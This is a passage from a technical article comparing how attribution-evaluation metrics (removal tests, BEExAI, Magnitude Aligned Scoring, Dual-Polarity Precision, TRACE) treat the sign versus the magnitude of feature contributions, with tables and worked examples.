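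With 90 per cent of the features removed, KAFT and KAFT-C rank the three methods in the same order as KEAR on all three small datasets. The ranking under |RAFT-C| is less clear. On MNIST, integrated gradients reduce accuracy to 11.35 per cent, the same as always predicting "1". On CIFAR10, all three methods are slightly worse than random.

Cai and colleagues then tested more methods on ImageNet with two networks, ResNet50 and the transformer SwinT. The table gives the accuracy with 40 per cent of the features removed. Higher accuracy is better when the test keeps the features with the highest signed values (KAFT-C), and lower accuracy is better when it removes those with the largest magnitudes (|RAFT-C|).

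| Method | ResNet50, keep highest | ResNet50, remove largest | SwinT, keep highest | SwinT, remove largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.3 | 43.3 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Plain gradient | 36.4 | 32.7 | 49.7 | 54.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.0 | 22.6 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
| Gradient times input | 46.2 | 29.2 | 55.9 | 53.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 51.9 | 25.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Expected gradients | 51.1 | 25.2 | 67.8 | 50.4 |
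| Smoothed integrated gradients | 57.6 | 22.3 | 69.3 | 38.5 |

SmoothGrad is the clearest example of how much the treatment of sign matters. On SwinT, it is the best method when the test uses magnitudes and the worst, below random, when the test uses signs. It finds the pixels the model is sensitive to but doesn't show which of them support the class.

Integrated gradients do well on ResNet50 but fail on SwinT, where removing the pixels with the largest attribution magnitudes harms performance less than removing random pixels. When 90 per cent of the features are removed, keeping the pixels that integrated gradients rank highest gives an accuracy of 9.9 per cent, compared with 8.0 per cent for random pixels and 42.9 per cent for smoothed integrated gradients. The maps often have high scores in uninformative parts of the image. Changing the removal order can't fix this, whether the cause is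 a flat output along the path or cancellation, as in the squared-difference example.

The experiments don't fully isolate the effect of sign. |RAFT-C| differs from ROAR both in how it ranks features and in how much of the network it retrains. |ROAR| changes only the ranking, but one result for it is not enough to compare methods. Other properties of a map also affect its grade. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR is persistently biased towards blurry maps. In the CIFAR10 experiment from 2021, smoothing alone brought one method's maps level with Grad-CAM.

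### Magnitudes in regression

*BEExAI*, a benchmark for models of tabular data, keeps the signs of contributions for classification and takes their absolute values for regression, where a model predicts a quantity such as a price. Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) argue that a prediction can approach its target from above or below, so negative contributions help to reach it just as positive ones do.

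They illustrate this with a model that predicts diamond prices. They removed features one at a time and tracked how well the remaining ones reproduced the prediction. When they ranked features by magnitude, the first removals had the largest effect and later ones had less and less. When they ranked by signed value, the curve changed sharply, flattened, then changed sharply again. The four-feature model behaves the same way. Removing its features in signed order changes its score by 3, 1, 0 and 3.

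Ranking by magnitude is the right choice for finding the features that move a prediction most. But part of its advantage comes from the evaluation, because for regression Sithakoul and colleagues also take the absolute value of the change in the prediction, which favours a ranking that ignores direction. The signs still have a clear meaning in regression, since a negative contribution lowers the predicted price. Combining a signed ranking with a signed change would test whether the method gets the signs right.

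### Scoring the size of contributions

Removal tests use only the order of the features, so adding the same constant to every pixel leaves the grade unchanged. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, propose a score that also depends on size. Their Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) restores pixels to a blurred image in order of magnitude. After each step $k$, it compares the model's response, $\mathrm{MR}_k$, with the share of the map's total magnitude restored so far:

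$$\mathrm{DR}_k = \frac{\sum_{i \le k}|A_i|}{\sum_i |A_i|}, \qquad \mathrm{AP}_k = |\mathrm{MR}_k - \mathrm{DR}_k| .$$

Here $A_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$. The insertion score is the average response minus the average penalty $\mathrm{AP}_k$. For one photograph of a warplane, a noisy version of integrated gradients had a response of 0.992 and a penalty of 0.183, for a score of 0.809. Guided backpropagation had a slightly lower response of 0.975 but a penalty of 0.067, for a higher score of 0.908.

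MAS penalises noise, but it can also penalise correct negative contributions. *FRInGe* (2026) reports that MAS replaces the insertion curve with its running maximum before computing the penalty, so the curve never falls, even when adding a feature lowers the model's score.

The four-feature model shows the effect if its score stands in for the class probability. Adding A, B, C and D in that order gives scores of 3, 0, 1 and 1. The running maximum is 3 throughout, or 1 after rescaling. The shares of the total magnitude are 3/7, 6/7, 1 and 1, so the correct map receives penalties of 4/7 and 1/7 in the first two steps. A rectified map, which deletes the evidence against the target, adds A and C first. Its rescaled running maximum is 3/4, 1, 1 and 1, the same as its shares of the total, so it gets no penalty and a better grade than the correct map.

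Walker and colleagues show that MAS ranks methods more consistently from image to image than most alternatives they tested. On ImageNet with a ResNet, MAS consistently ranked guided backpropagation above integrated gradients and the plain gradient. Consistency isn't enough, however, because guided backpropagation gives almost the same map for the most likely and least likely classes, and a test that explains only one class can't detect this.

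### Localisation scores with and without signs

A localisation score measures how much of a map lies inside a mask, an outline someone drew around the object. Cedro and Chlebus (2026) object in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* that such scores commonly square or rectify the contributions first. Squaring counts evidence against the class as support, and rectifying drops that evidence.

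Their alternative, Dual-Polarity Precision, grades the two signs separately. Let $G$ be the mask, and $R^+(p)$ and $R^-(p)$ the positive and negative parts of the contribution at pixel $p$. Then

$$P_{\text{pos}} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R^+(p)}{\sum_p R^+(p)}, \qquad P_{\text{neg}} = \frac{\sum_{p \notin G} R^-(p)}{\sum_p R^-(p)},$$

and the score is their average. (A small constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.) A perfect map has all its positive contributions on the object and all its negative ones outside it.

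Suppose A and C lie on the object and D lies outside it. The table compares the scores when B, which contributes −3, lies on the object and when it lies outside.

| Position of B | Share inside after rectifying | Share inside after squaring | Dual-Polarity Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the object | 1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| On the object | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Rectifying gives both maps full marks. Squaring prefers the map with the negative contribution on the object, while Dual-Polarity Precision prefers the other one.

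Cedro and Chlebus applied the score to 11 image models, five attribution methods and three datasets: chest X-rays with COVID-19 infections, chest X-rays with collapsed lungs, and photographs of pets. They compared the score with Relevance Rank Accuracy, which takes as many top-ranked pixels as the mask contains and measures the share that falls inside the mask.

Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, another approximation of Shapley values, scored between 0.495 and 0.504 on every model and dataset. A map with random signs would score 0.5, so these methods' signs had almost no relation to the masks. The plain gradient also scored about 0.5, but its sign doesn't distinguish support from opposition, so this score is little evidence of its quality. Shuffling patches between images did better on the COVID-19 X-rays, scoring up to 0.614.

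Grad-CAM's scores need a different baseline. A rectified map has no negative part, so $P_{\text{neg}}$ is 0 and the total can't exceed 0.5. By Cedro and Chlebus's formula, a map with the same positive value everywhere scores half the mask's share of the image. The masks cover 29.7 per cent of the pet photographs on average, so the baseline for rectified maps is about 0.15. Cedro and Chlebus give it as 0 and conclude that Grad-CAM, which scores from 0.155 to 0.225 on these photographs, is clearly above it. Grad-CAM's lowest scores are hardly better than that of a uniform positive map.

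The new score also reversed some comparisons between models. For integrated gradients on the COVID-19 X-rays, ResNet-34 ranked first among the ResNets by rank accuracy, but the much larger ResNet-101 ranked first by Dual-Polarity Precision. The reversal is statistically significant but matters little in practice, since the two scores were 0.498 and 0.503. The study's main conclusion, that larger models don't reliably give better explanations, holds with both measures.

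Dual-Polarity Precision assumes that all evidence for a class lies on the object and all evidence against the class lies outside it. This assumption is about the world rather than the model, so if a classifier recognises a husky by the snow, a map that correctly shows this will score badly.

### Comparing the sign with the right answer

A benchmark with known answers can check whether a model used the evidence in the right direction. *TRACE* (Morais, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about sound. It assembles ten-second clips from recorded sounds, so the timing of each sound is known, and asks yes-or-no questions such as whether a dog barked before a door slammed. It estimates the Shapley value of each half-second window by silencing windows of the clip.

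The target is the logit of the answer the model gave minus the logit of the other answer. A positive contribution therefore supports the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. The benchmark measures the share of the clip's total attribution that falls in the windows containing the relevant event, counting only positive contributions, only negative ones, or the magnitudes of all contributions. An answer counts as grounded if the event receives more attribution per second than the clip as a whole.

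Across five models, accuracy ranged from 55.0 to 78.4 per cent, but the average share of attribution on the relevant event ranged only from 0.259 to 0.306. Between 66.6 and 72.5 per cent of the wrong answers were grounded. A score that measures only where the attribution falls would give those explanations a good grade, even though the model drew the wrong conclusion from the relevant sound.

Morais and colleagues therefore split the grounded cases by the dominant sign on the event. In 34.5 to 48.8 per cent of all cases, the event favoured the correct answer. In 23.6 to 38.6 per cent, it favoured the wrong one. (One sentence in the paper limits the second group to wrong answers, but the reported shares are too large for that.)

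The sign can also show that a model used a sound correctly but answered wrongly for another reason. Suppose a model that tends to answer "no" is asked whether there is a dog. Its margin for "no" is 3 with silence and 1 with a barking dog, so it wrongly answers "no" when the dog barks. The contributions to that answer sum to 1 − 3 = −2, so the bark counted towards "yes" but didn't overcome the model's tendency. With absolute values, this case would look the same as one in which the bark had pushed the model towards "no".

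The estimates for single clips are rough because each uses only about five random orders of the 20 windows, so Morais and colleagues limit their conclusions to averages over thousands of questions.
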